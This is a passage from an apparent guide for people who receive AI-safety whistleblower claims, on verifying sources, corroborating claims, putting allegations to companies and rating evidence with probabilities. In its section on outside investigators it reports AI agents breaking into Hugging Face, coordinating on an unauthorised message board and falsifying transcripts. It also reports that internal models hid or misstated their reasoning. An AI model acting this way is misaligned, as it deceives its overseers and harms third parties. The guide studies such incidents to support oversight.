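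One bad page can also discredit the rest. CSIS's *The Macron Leaks* concludes that a few poor forgeries, together with a public and media that had learned from the 2016 US election, discredited the whole operation. However, the victim of a leak has a reason to claim that parts of it are false. Lawfare's *The Macron Leaks* recounts that Macron's campaign alleged forgeries on the evening of the leak, just before a legal ban on campaigning began at midnight. The campaign was right that some documents were forged, but a company could make the same claim about a completely authentic leak. A recipient who hears this claim should ask which pages are false and what the real ones contain.

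### Checking the engineer's screenshot

The recipient kept the file as it arrived and recorded its hash that day. If the filename gives the morning of 12 March, that fits the engineer's account, but anyone can rename a file. The safety framework's section on biological risks requires the longer test but accepts results from a closely related model instead. The names on the page don't conflict with anything the company had published by March.

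The numbers on the page allow a better check. Suppose the page shows that the test began at 6 p.m. on 9 March and that the model had answered 6,000 of 9,000 questions by 10 a.m. on 12 March, 64 hours later. That is about 94 questions an hour. At that speed, the other 3,000 would take 32 hours, until 6 p.m. on 13 March. If the company released the model at 4 p.m. on 12 March, the test could have finished before the release only if it had sped up more than fivefold. The former safety tester thinks that would have required many more machines, and finds the original speed plausible for a test of this kind.

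This makes it less likely that the run finished later that morning, which the interview had left open. But this inference depends on the page being real, and the engineer could have changed the numbers in a browser before taking the screenshot. Someone who maintains the testing software would also know which numbers look right. The checks are therefore best at catching outsiders, and the lawyer has already confirmed that the engineer is not an outsider.

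Even if the page were real, it would not show which version the company released or whether the company had met the requirement some other way. The recipient should record the screenshot as "consistent with the engineer's account, not authenticated". The recipient would learn much more from the software's log of the run than from further study of the screenshot, but the company holds the log.

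## Corroborating the claim and hearing the company

The engineer's account and the screenshot come from the same person, so they count as one source even if they agree. Corroboration has to come from evidence that doesn't derive from the engineer. The company holds the log of the test, so the recipient has to look for other people and records, and at some point ask the company.

### Tracing each account to its origin

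Suppose two more employees tell a journalist that the company released the model before finishing the test. One heard it from the engineer, and the other read it in a message from a colleague who had heard it from the engineer. The journalist has three accounts but only one source, so if the engineer misread the page, all three are wrong.

To trace a claim to its origin, the journalist asks each person where they heard it, as in the interview with the engineer, then asks whoever they name, and continues until they reach someone who saw the event or a record of it. If contacting the next person would expose a source, the journalist stops there, and the notes should give the origin as unknown. Drawing the accounts as a family tree helps, because accounts that share an origin count as one.

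Shared mistakes can also reveal a common origin. Two employees who give the same wrong release time probably didn't arrive at it separately. Dates help too, since an account written on 13 March can't derive from a rumour that began in April.

Two people can be independent on one point and not on another. If a second engineer also opened the status page on the morning of 12 March, they are a separate witness to what it showed, and could rule out that the first engineer altered the screenshot. But if the page was out of date, both engineers got the wrong information. Only someone who didn't rely on the page, such as a member of the team that marks the answers, could help establish whether it was up to date.

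### What two dozen sources can establish

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) attributes this to "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates", some of whom work outside the two companies.

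Other outlets soon repeated the story, including IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Both credit Axios for what the insiders said, so neither independently corroborates it. Some details also changed in the retelling. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) describes the two dozen sources as "more than 20 interviews" and calls them researchers in its headline. It also reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger sees a "nonzero chance" that AI will destroy humanity within a decade, although he had put the chance above 10%.

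Two dozen sources are good evidence that people at both companies are seriously divided, because that many people are unlikely to be wrong about whether their colleagues are arguing. Mills writes that some insiders think the problem is fixable and others want to stop training new models. But the number of sources doesn't show how common either view is, since worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter.

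A petition asking the US government to slow AI development gives a somewhat better idea. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes a guess by Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, that she and the 1,385 other signatories made up 8–10% of staff at the leading companies. That would put total staff at 14,000 to 17,000, of which two dozen is a tiny fraction. However, someone can sign such a petition without thinking that any existing model is too dangerous to release.

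The report establishes much less about the models themselves. According to Mills's sources, the internal models were difficult or even impossible to control in tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false version of it. But Mills doesn't report how many of the sources saw such a test, which model it involved or how often the behaviour occurred, and she cites no test records. If four of the 24 sources had watched the same test and told the other twenty about it, the claim about the models would rest on a single test, even though all 24 could still be counted as sources on staff opinion.

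The researcher she quotes on deception predicted that if companies keep going until models are smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This could be right even if no current model has done so.

Neither company disputed the report in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said "the hardest safety work is still ahead". These replies fit what the sources said about the general problem, but they don't confirm any particular test result.

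### Five ways to corroborate the engineer's claim

The table ranks the methods from weakest to strongest for this claim, but the order would be different for other claims. For example, public records alone could settle a claim that the company changed its safety framework after the release.

| Method | What it could add | Strength | Risk to the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public records | What the framework requires and what the system card omits | Weak, because they can't show whether the test finished | Almost none |
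| Former staff | How the company usually handles a late test | Weak to moderate, unless they were still there in March | Low if the questions are general |
| Second insider | Whether the test finished, and on which version | Moderate to strong if they know it separately | High, and the second insider is at risk too |
| Outside evaluator with access | The log, the model's answers and explanations from staff | Strong, within the limits the company sets | Low if the evaluator reviews many tests |
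| Regulator's demand for records | The log and the decision to release | Strongest, if the law compels the company to comply | Low if the demand is broad, higher if it names one log |

The recipient has already checked the public records, which provide a reason, independent of the engineer, to ask about the test. A former employee may know that the company often reused results from related models.

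It's usually best to wait for a second insider to come forward. Someone whom the recipient approaches may report the contact to the company, and a question about 12 March would reveal that somebody has talked. If the recipient does approach someone, a general question such as "How did testing go for the spring release?" is safer, and the answer is stronger evidence if the person mentions the unfinished test unprompted. The recipient shouldn't ask the engineer to find a colleague who will confirm the story. That would expose the engineer, and the two would probably discuss what they remember, so their accounts would no longer be independent.

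A regulator can protect the engineer by demanding the records of every test on every model the company released that half-year. The log then arrives among hundreds of others. This takes the regulator's staff longer, but the company can't tell which log they wanted.

A company may comply only partly with a demand that has no legal force. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, Representative Casar's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 10 August with questions based on public disclosures. OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later, the office called the response "insufficient" because OpenAI hadn't released the logs, though it had revealed what Casar considered significant security errors.

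On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when it had learned that its agents might be using other websites to coordinate, and when it had told its board's safety committee about the breaches. These are good questions because the answers are dates, which someone can later check against records. The first question also drew on outside researchers' findings, so asking it didn't point to anyone inside the company.

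### What METR and Redwood could examine

METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, got further than either politician. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains what OpenAI let the three investigators see of the Hugging Face attack and on what terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood joined them on a contract.

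They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice, first to answer questions about how it had assembled the data and then to give them more complete data. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

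The extra visits helped the investigators correct a misreading. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage in a project, but it was an agent's name. An evaluator who has only two days may never discover such a mistake.

OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators couldn't examine earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or the fixes it planned, and they didn't check the claims in the company's separate report. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from what they published. Their private report quoted the models' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public one. In return, they could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions without the text mentioning it, and they wrote that it hadn't.

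The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. There was far too much text for them to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some relevant messages were missing from the data, and some records were false because the agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such falsifications, though all were small. So even an evaluator who gets the original log may have to check whether it has been altered.

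METR depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get.

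The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wanted investigators to trace such behaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether the company's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. Checking the engineer's claim requires far less, because an evaluator who could see the company's test records for March might need only an hour to establish when the run ended.

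### Putting the allegation to the company

A recipient who plans to accuse the company should first ask it to respond, even if the evidence looks strong. The company may know that a contractor finished the test on 10 March, and perhaps nobody else would mention it. A support organisation that is only advising the engineer has no reason to contact the company.

Before questioning the company, the recipient tells the engineer and the lawyer what it will ask and when, because the question could start a leak investigation the same day. A regulator should first order the company to preserve its records. But a newspaper that waits until an hour before publication to ask gives the company no real chance to reply, and may print a story that the company could have disproved with one email.

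The question might read:

> Your safety framework requires the longer biological-weapons test before release, unless you have results from a closely related model. The system card for the model you released on 12 March doesn't mention the test. Did you complete it on the version you released, and if so, when? If you relied on another model's results, which model? We'd be grateful for a reply by 5 p.m. on Thursday.

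Any careful reader of the two public documents could have written this. It leaves out the screenshot, the status page, the number of questions answered and any sign that someone inside has talked. Withholding those details also makes the answer more useful, because the company can't fit its account to evidence it hasn't seen.

To treat a company fairly, a recipient can withhold only so much from it. "Did you cut corners on safety?" is too vague for a company to answer, and the company should hear every serious allegation before a newspaper prints it, particularly one about an identifiable person. If the newspaper later wants to publish that the model had answered two-thirds of the questions, it has to write to the company again with that figure. If the engineer and the lawyer decide that the figure would identify the engineer, the newspaper should leave it out of both the letter and the story.

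How long to wait depends on how much the company has to look up and how much harm the delay would do. Someone with access could find the date in minutes, but the press office has to find that person and then get a lawyer's approval. Two or three working days seems fair for a model that is already public. A regulator with forty questions might allow three weeks. If the company were about to release the model, a few hours could be justified. A company that asks for more time should get it if it can explain what it is checking.

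| Reply | Example | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific denial | "We completed the test on the released version on 10 March" | Fairly strong evidence, because a record could expose it as false. Ask for that record, and ask the engineer what could explain the difference. |
| Narrow denial | "We completed all the testing our framework requires" | It could be true even if this test was unfinished. Ask what the company counts as meeting the requirement. |
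| Vague denial | "These claims are misleading, and safety is our priority" | Very weak evidence, because the company could send it whether or not the claim is true. |
| Silence | No reply by Thursday | Weak evidence too. The company may never discuss its tests, or its lawyers may have told it not to. |

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Details of a biological-weapons test can be hazardous, and competitors would gain from knowing how a model works. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the recent arrest of a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. But companies can take the case for secrecy too far. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against whistleblower protection laws, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets.

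The recipient can ask for something that doesn't threaten those interests. For example, the company could show an expert whom both sides trust the model's name and the date the test ended, but not the test's contents. If the company refuses even that, secrecy is a less convincing explanation. If it agrees and the date supports its account, the recipient should accept that date as readily as one that supported the engineer.

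### Why OpenAI dismissed three researchers

A company may answer an allegation by attacking the person it believes is the source, and the recipient of the allegation may be able to establish little about the attack. An example is the dispute over Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, co-authored by Wang, arguing that developers should preserve the ability to read this reasoning. By the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing models that would do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar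 one at OpenAI.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Balesni says that he removed company secrets before sharing his proposal with Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation and wrote to Greenblatt through the company's chat system and on Signal. Staff disagreed about how much the investigators should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from them, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access.

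On 1 September, a technology news site reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", but within weeks the company was looking for a leaker. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and, according to Balesni, named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The staff saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called all three researchers into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

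The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies on 8 October, along with their accounts of the dismissals. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts by Korbak and Wang, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports what each says the company told them.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's later comment |
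|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | It hadn't approved the use of Signal, but this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The same |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove access she no longer needed, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

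OpenAI's comment on Wang leaves it unclear what she did wrong. If the access was acceptable, the company must have objected to something else, but it hasn't explained what. Wang says she didn't share the email's contents with anyone. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters, and METR has since hired him.

OpenAI's accusations against the three researchers have become more serious. It first accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", as quoted by Common Dreams. On 9 October, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it wrote that the breach went beyond what the researchers' letter described. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that they had broken its policies more than once. Later still, it used the phrase "pattern of misconduct", quoted in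 The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI did not identify the information, the date or the rule in any of these statements.

The researchers haven't been able to prove their side either. They published their letter and their recollections of what OpenAI told them, but they say OpenAI gave them no written explanation they could show anyone. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. A copy of what he sent would help show whether he did. Neither side seems to have published the Signal messages, and some presumably no longer exist.

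One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a pretext to stop working with METR, has not come true so far. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

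### When the company has dismissed the source

A company that says it dismissed someone for mishandling information is an interested party, and the recipient should check its claim as carefully as the source's own. The company is asserting at least that the person broke a rule and that it dismissed them for that reason. Neither shows whether what the person says about AI safety is true. Even if Korbak broke a rule about Signal, the investigators' findings on Hugging Face are based on records that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI also agrees with the three researchers that companies should preserve the ability to monitor their models.

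There is some evidence that OpenAI didn't dismiss them for their opinions, since it had tolerated such criticism, at least for a time. Mowshowitz quotes an earlier post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone.

OpenAI has been in a similar dispute before. In April 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers and that the leak allegation was a pretext, a claim Mowshowitz finds credible. If OpenAI used a pretext then, it is somewhat more likely to have used one in 2026, but the earlier case can't show what happened in the later one.

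OpenAI's refusal to give details is hard to interpret. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private, and even Mowshowitz accepts that it might have legal and ethical reasons not to explain a justified dismissal. Privacy doesn't explain why the company wouldn't give the details to the researchers, as Balesni has invited it to do, but a written explanation could reveal how it looks for leaks or help the researchers sue. Balesni has also suggested a third possibility, that it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

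Representative Greg Casar responded to the first report with "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers" before OpenAI or the three researchers had given detailed accounts. That was premature. It would also be premature to refuse to listen to the researchers because OpenAI said they had broken its trust. A recipient should record that OpenAI dismissed them and accuses them of mishandling information, that they deny the accusation, and that the reason for the dismissals is unresolved. Headlines saying that OpenAI fired them "over Signal chats" go beyond the evidence, because OpenAI said Signal wasn't the only reason and Wang reports a different one.

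If a dismissed source gives written permission, the recipient can ask the company for the date of the dismissal, the rule and the document concerned. The company could then no longer refuse on grounds of the person's privacy, though it could still refuse because of a possible lawsuit. As with the engineer's lost promotion, the recipient should also find out what the source said before the dismissal. The kind of misconduct matters too. Proof that someone had forged a document would be a strong reason to distrust their screenshots, but use of an unapproved messaging app is little evidence of dishonesty.

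In this case, the alleged misconduct was largely contact with outsiders. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary with two co-authors who also criticise OpenAI, argues that the company promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. That fairly describes how it looks to other staff, but it assumes that the promise covered whatever the three shared. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Without such rules, an employee can't be sure which conversations are allowed, and a company can decide afterwards that one wasn't.

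This also weakens outside evaluation. METR and Redwood needed OpenAI staff to answer questions and find missing data, and Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Anthropic has tried to make the limits clearer. Under its agreement with METR, employees should share information except in certain categories, such as the design of its models.

Recipients who tell sources to use Signal should also tell them what happened to these three. Disappearing messages protect a source if someone steals or searches the phone, but a company may treat them as a sign of concealment. A source who is later accused also can't use them to show what they sent. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator should probably use the channel their employer has approved. The engineer has no approved channel to a newspaper, so the lawyer should explain beforehand what to do if the company asks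 to see a phone.

### The company's answer

The engineer's company replies on Wednesday: "We completed all the testing our safety framework requires before release." This denial is narrow, so the recipient asks again whether the company finished the longer test on the version it released. The company then says it relied on complete results from an earlier, closely related model. It won't name that model or say when the test ended.

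The company hasn't disputed that the test on the released version was unfinished. It now claims that this didn't matter, which the framework allows if the released model was similar enough to one already tested. The recipient asks the engineer about this through the lawyer, without suggesting which earlier model the company might mean. The engineer remembers one that finished the longer test in January, but doesn't know how much the company changed it before March.

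## Rating the evidence and deciding what to do

The recipient now has the engineer's account, a lawyer's statement about the engineer's job, a screenshot that nobody could authenticate and two evasive answers from the company. Whoever decides whether this is enough to act on may never have spoken to the engineer. Intelligence services and police forces have long attached short codes to each report to help with such decisions.

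### Two codes for rating a report

The Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses, gives every report a letter for the source and a number for the information. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) lists the labels that American officers used. It calls the number scale "accuracy", but NATO now calls it "credibility".

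| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: Completely reliable | 1: Confirmed by other sources |
| B: Usually reliable | 2: Probably true |
| C: Fairly reliable | 3: Possibly true |
| D: Not usually reliable | 4: Doubtfully true |
| E: Unreliable | 5: Improbable |
| F: Reliability cannot be judged | 6: Truth cannot be judged |

A report that is probably true, from a fairly reliable source, gets C2. The letter rates the source's reliability, which officers judge mainly from how often the source's earlier reports turned out to be true. The engineer has made only one report, so the letter has to be F, even after the lawyer has confirmed the engineer's job. A stranger with a fake badge would also get F. Most AI insiders probably approach a recipient only once, so nearly all of them would get F. Even a long series of reports doesn't help if nobody has verified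 them, as with Curveball's almost 100 reports.

The College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report* describes a simpler system that British police use, called 3×5×2. It grades the source as reliable, untested or not reliable. Five letters then describe mostly how the source knows the information. A means the source witnessed it, B means the source heard it from someone else but separate evidence supports it, C means the source only heard it, D means there is no way to assess it, and E means the officer suspects it is false. The final two codes show whether other bodies may use the report freely or only under conditions. HMRC's *The National Intelligence Model (5x5x5)* describes an older version with five grades for the source, from "always reliable" to "untested".

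The police system suits the engineer better. It rates a first-time source as "untested". The College of Policing says this doesn't necessarily mean unreliable, but officers should try to find corroboration before acting. What the engineer saw on the status page gets 2A, and the lunchtime rumour that managers knew gets 2C, so a reader can tell what the engineer saw from what the engineer only heard. But a false claim to have seen the page would also get 2A unless the officer had a reason to suspect a lie.

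The guidance is also slightly inconsistent about first-time sources. A "reliable" source must be competent and have given accurate information before, and staff must record anyone who fails either test as "not reliable". Read literally, that would include every first-time source, although the "untested" grade exists for them. A recipient who borrows the system should drop that instruction.

### How officers used the Admiralty code

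Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied how the US Army used the code in practice by counting the ratings on its messages. Ringel, Baker and colleagues (1969) explain in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* that the count covered every message two divisions filed during seven days of a field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports carried ratings. Of the ratings that officers gave, 87% paired the letter with the matching number, such as A with 1 or C with 3, and 74% were B2.

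Some of those B2 ratings were probably right. The reports nearly always came from the army's own troops and patrols, and Ringel and colleagues note that such exercises rarely included deceptive messages. But a commander with a hundred reports, three-quarters of them rated B2, can't use the ratings to choose among them. B2 is also a comfortable rating to give, because it makes a report sound useful without committing the officer to saying it is certainly true.

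The researchers then gave officers a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that led to a rating, but it made them neither faster nor more accurate. In the same study, officers on an intelligence course gave credibility ratings that differed from the school's answers about half the time.

Samet tested how readers interpret the ratings. He had 37 army captains near the end of an intelligence course complete the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, they saw 100 pairs of reports. One report in each pair said the enemy would attack camp X and the other said camp Y, and the report with the better source always had the less credible information. The captains judged which attack was more likely. They chose the camp with the more credible report 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

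In another task, the captains turned the labels into probabilities. One thought information from a "fairly reliable" source had a 40% chance of being true, and another thought 80%. Their estimates for "possibly true" had the same spread. The captains agreed much better on the order of the ratings, so they knew B2 was better than C3 but not how much confidence either deserved. Only ten of the 37 treated the two scales as independent, as the army's manual required, and 24 said they couldn't truly judge one without the other.

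This was a small study of invented camps, and 16 of the captains had never used the scales before the course. Later work suggests that lack of training isn't the only problem. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts to judge information with different combinations of the two ratings. The analysts thought that a highly credible report from an unreliable source (E1) was more likely to be accurate than an improbable report from a reliable one (A5), but they judged A5 more trustworthy. An editor who asks a colleague "Do you trust this?" may therefore get a different answer than by asking the useful question, "How likely is this to be true?"

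Irwin and Mandel (2019) reviewed such methods in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* and argued that the methods "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity". They would replace the all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines that suit the context. That seems right for AI insiders. The police letters are worth keeping in the notes because they separate what the engineer saw from what the engineer heard. But nobody can tell from "2A" how likely the claim is to be true or whether to act on it.

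### Updating the odds

Samet suggested replacing both scales with a single number, the probability that the report is true given everything known about it. A screener can estimate this probability by starting with the base rate, the share of comparable reports that turn out to be true, and adjusting it for each new piece of evidence.

The calculation is easier with odds than with probabilities. If 30 in every 100 comparable reports are true and 70 are false, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The recipient multiplies the odds by this ratio. The recipient can then convert the new odds to a probability by dividing them by one plus the new odds.

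This example rates the claim that the longer biological-weapons test on the released version was unfinished at release, using only the evidence available before the company replied. All the figures are invented. Suppose 80% of people who make a true claim like this have a job that gave them access, compared with 40% of those who make a false one. The lawyer's confirmation then has a ratio of 2. Suppose also that, among people with access, 90% of those making a true claim could produce a screenshot as consistent as the engineer's, compared with 60% of those making a false one, who could forge the page or misread a real one. The screenshot then has a ratio of 1.5.

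Suppose a second employee gets in touch, unprompted, and says they were still waiting for the model's answers when the company announced the release. Such a witness might come forward in 30% of cases where the claim is true and 5% of cases where it is false, a ratio of 6.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 0.43 | 30% |
| Confirmed access | 2 | 0.86 | 46% |
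| Consistent screenshot | 1.5 | 1.29 | 56% |
| Independent second witness | 6 | 7.71 | 89% |

If the second employee had only heard the story from the engineer, they would repeat it whether or not the engineer had read the page correctly. The likelihood ratio for the second account would then be close to 1, and the probability would stay near 56%. A recipient who hadn't traced the source of that account would believe the probability had risen to 89%.

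Evidence can also lower the odds. A second employee who was in a position to know might say that the test had finished. If the employee would be six times more likely to say this when the claim was false than when it was true, the recipient would divide the odds of 1.29 by 6, and the claim's probability would fall to about 18%.

Each ratio depends on how well the evidence would fit a false claim as well as a true one, which is easy to overlook. The screenshot fits the claim perfectly, but its ratio is low because it would also fit a false claim by someone who knows the software. Each ratio also has to take account of the evidence already counted. Few outsiders could make a technically convincing screenshot, so on its own it might seem to deserve a ratio of 4. But if the recipient has already counted the engineer's access, part of that 4 would count the same access again.

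### When the inputs are guesses

The obvious objection is that nobody has measured any of these numbers, and the hotline figures can't replace them. A result of 89% comes from multiplying four guesses, but an editor might mistake it for a measurement and trust it more than a colleague who says "probably".

The recipient can partly answer this objection by repeating the calculation with the lowest and highest figures it could defend for each input.

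| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| Confirmed access | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Consistent screenshot | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Independent second witness | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| **Result without the second witness** | 23% | 56% | 83% |
| **Result with the second witness** | 47% | 89% | 98% |

The ranges are wide, as they should be with evidence this thin, but they can still help colleagues find where they disagree. If one says 40% and another says 80%, comparing their inputs may show that they disagree only about the screenshot, and they can then ask the former safety tester about it. It helps if two or three people write down their ranges before discussing them, so that the most senior person's guess doesn't sway the others.

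Numbers also let the recipient check later how accurate its guesses were. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) point out that measuring accuracy requires a clearly defined event and a numerical probability. "Probably true" doesn't meet that requirement because people use the same phrase for different degrees of uncertainty (Dhami, 2018).

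A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who said 89% scores 0.01 if the claim proves true and 0.79 if it proves false. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so a recipient whose average is above 0.25 would do better by saying 50% for every claim. Samet proposed checking the probabilities as a group. Of all the reports given a 70% chance, about 70% should turn out to be true.

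A small newsroom may need years to collect enough cases for either check. Many claims never get a definite answer, and those that do are mostly ones that someone pursued, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the newsroom judged the messages it closed. Until a recipient has a track record, it should assume that its high probability estimates are too high. In studies with moderately difficult questions, people who say they are 90% sure are typically right only about 75% of the time.

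### How sure to be before acting

The earlier nine-to-one comparison of harms, which gave a threshold of one in ten, follows from a general rule. Let *a* be the harm of acting if the claim is false, *f* the harm of failing to act if it is true, and *p* the probability that it is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *a*. Not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *f*. Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which means when

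*p* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *f*)

A regulator could ask the company for its test records. If the engineer is wrong, the company's lawyers and the regulator's staff lose some days of work. If the engineer is right and the regulator never asks, a model with unmeasured dangers stays on the market. If we count the second harm as 20 times the first, asking is justified when the chance that the engineer is right exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. The engineer's claim passes that threshold even with the low figures and no second witness.

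A false public accusation does lasting damage, so we score its harm as 9. If a regulator already has the case, the harm of not making the accusation could be as low as 1, because the records will probably settle the matter anyway. The threshold is then 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%, and even an independent second witness would leave the claim just short of it.

The figure for failing to act is low, even though the model is equally dangerous in both examples, because *f* should measure only what is lost by not taking this particular step when the next best one is still available. If no regulator had the power to ask for the records, publication might be the only way to get anyone to look, and *f* would be much higher. If both figures were 9, the threshold for accusing the company would fall to 50%.

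These harm scores are guesses too, and someone who wants to publish can choose scores that justify it. Working backwards from the odds is a useful check. At 56%, the odds that the claim is true are about 1.3 to 1, so acting is right unless acting on a false claim would be more than 1.3 times as bad as ignoring a true one. At 89%, the threshold is 7.7 times. People who can't agree whether to score a harm at 9 or 12 may still agree that it is more than twice as bad as another.

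The formula also leaves out harm that acting causes whether or not the claim is true, especially harm to the source. If *s* is that harm, the threshold becomes (*a* + *s*) ÷ (*a* + *f*). If requesting one specific log would point to the engineer, and that harm is rated 2, the threshold for the request rises from 5% to 14%. The broader request, for every test record from that half-year, brings it back down. If *s* is greater than *f*, no probability is high enough, and the recipient should look for another way to act.

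### Six possible decisions

In the invented case, no second witness has come forward, but the company has replied that it relied on results from an earlier model. If it had finished the longer test on the released version, it could have said so. Suppose a company would be five times more likely to give this answer if the test was unfinished than if it was finished. The odds that the test was unfinished then rise from 1.29 to 6.4, and the probability rises from 56% to 87%.

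However, an unfinished test breaks the company's policy only if the earlier results didn't count. The recipient knows almost nothing about how much the model changed between January and March. If there is a 50% chance that the two versions were too different for the earlier results to count, the probability of a breach is half of 87%, or about 43%. With a ratio between 2 and 10 for the company's answer, a chance between 20% and 80% that the versions were too different, and the low and high figures from before, the probability of a breach is between 7% and 78%. This range is very wide, but all of it is above the threshold for requesting records and below the threshold for a public accusation.

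**Close.** The recipient stops work on a claim when a record refutes it or when the claim, even if true, concerns nothing the recipient can help with. If the safety framework hadn't required the longer test, closing would have been right within ten minutes. Doubt alone is a poor reason to close a serious claim that an easy check could still settle.

**Hold** means the recipient keeps the file open but does nothing for now. It should set a date to look again and write down what would restart the work, such as a second witness or a new version of the system card. Otherwise, holding the report amounts to ignoring it. A newspaper might hold the accusation of a breach until it learns which earlier model the company meant.

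A support organisation or a newspaper can't demand the company's log, but it can suggest that the engineer go to California's Attorney General through the lawyer. This is usually better than passing on the file for the engineer, who keeps control and can use the legal protection for reports to officials. If the engineer agrees to let the organisation or newspaper pass on the information, it can copy the conditions that British police attach to shared reports. One condition lets the receiving body combine the information with its own but requires it to ask the originator before acting on it directly. The College of Policing also makes the organisation that first received the information responsible for the risk to the source, even after others have it.

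**Requesting records** is the best decision for a regulator with the power to enforce the request. Besides the half-year's test records, the request should cover any analysis the company used to justify relying on another model's results. That analysis now matters more than the status page. It supports the company if it dates from February, but not if it dates from the week after the recipient's first question.

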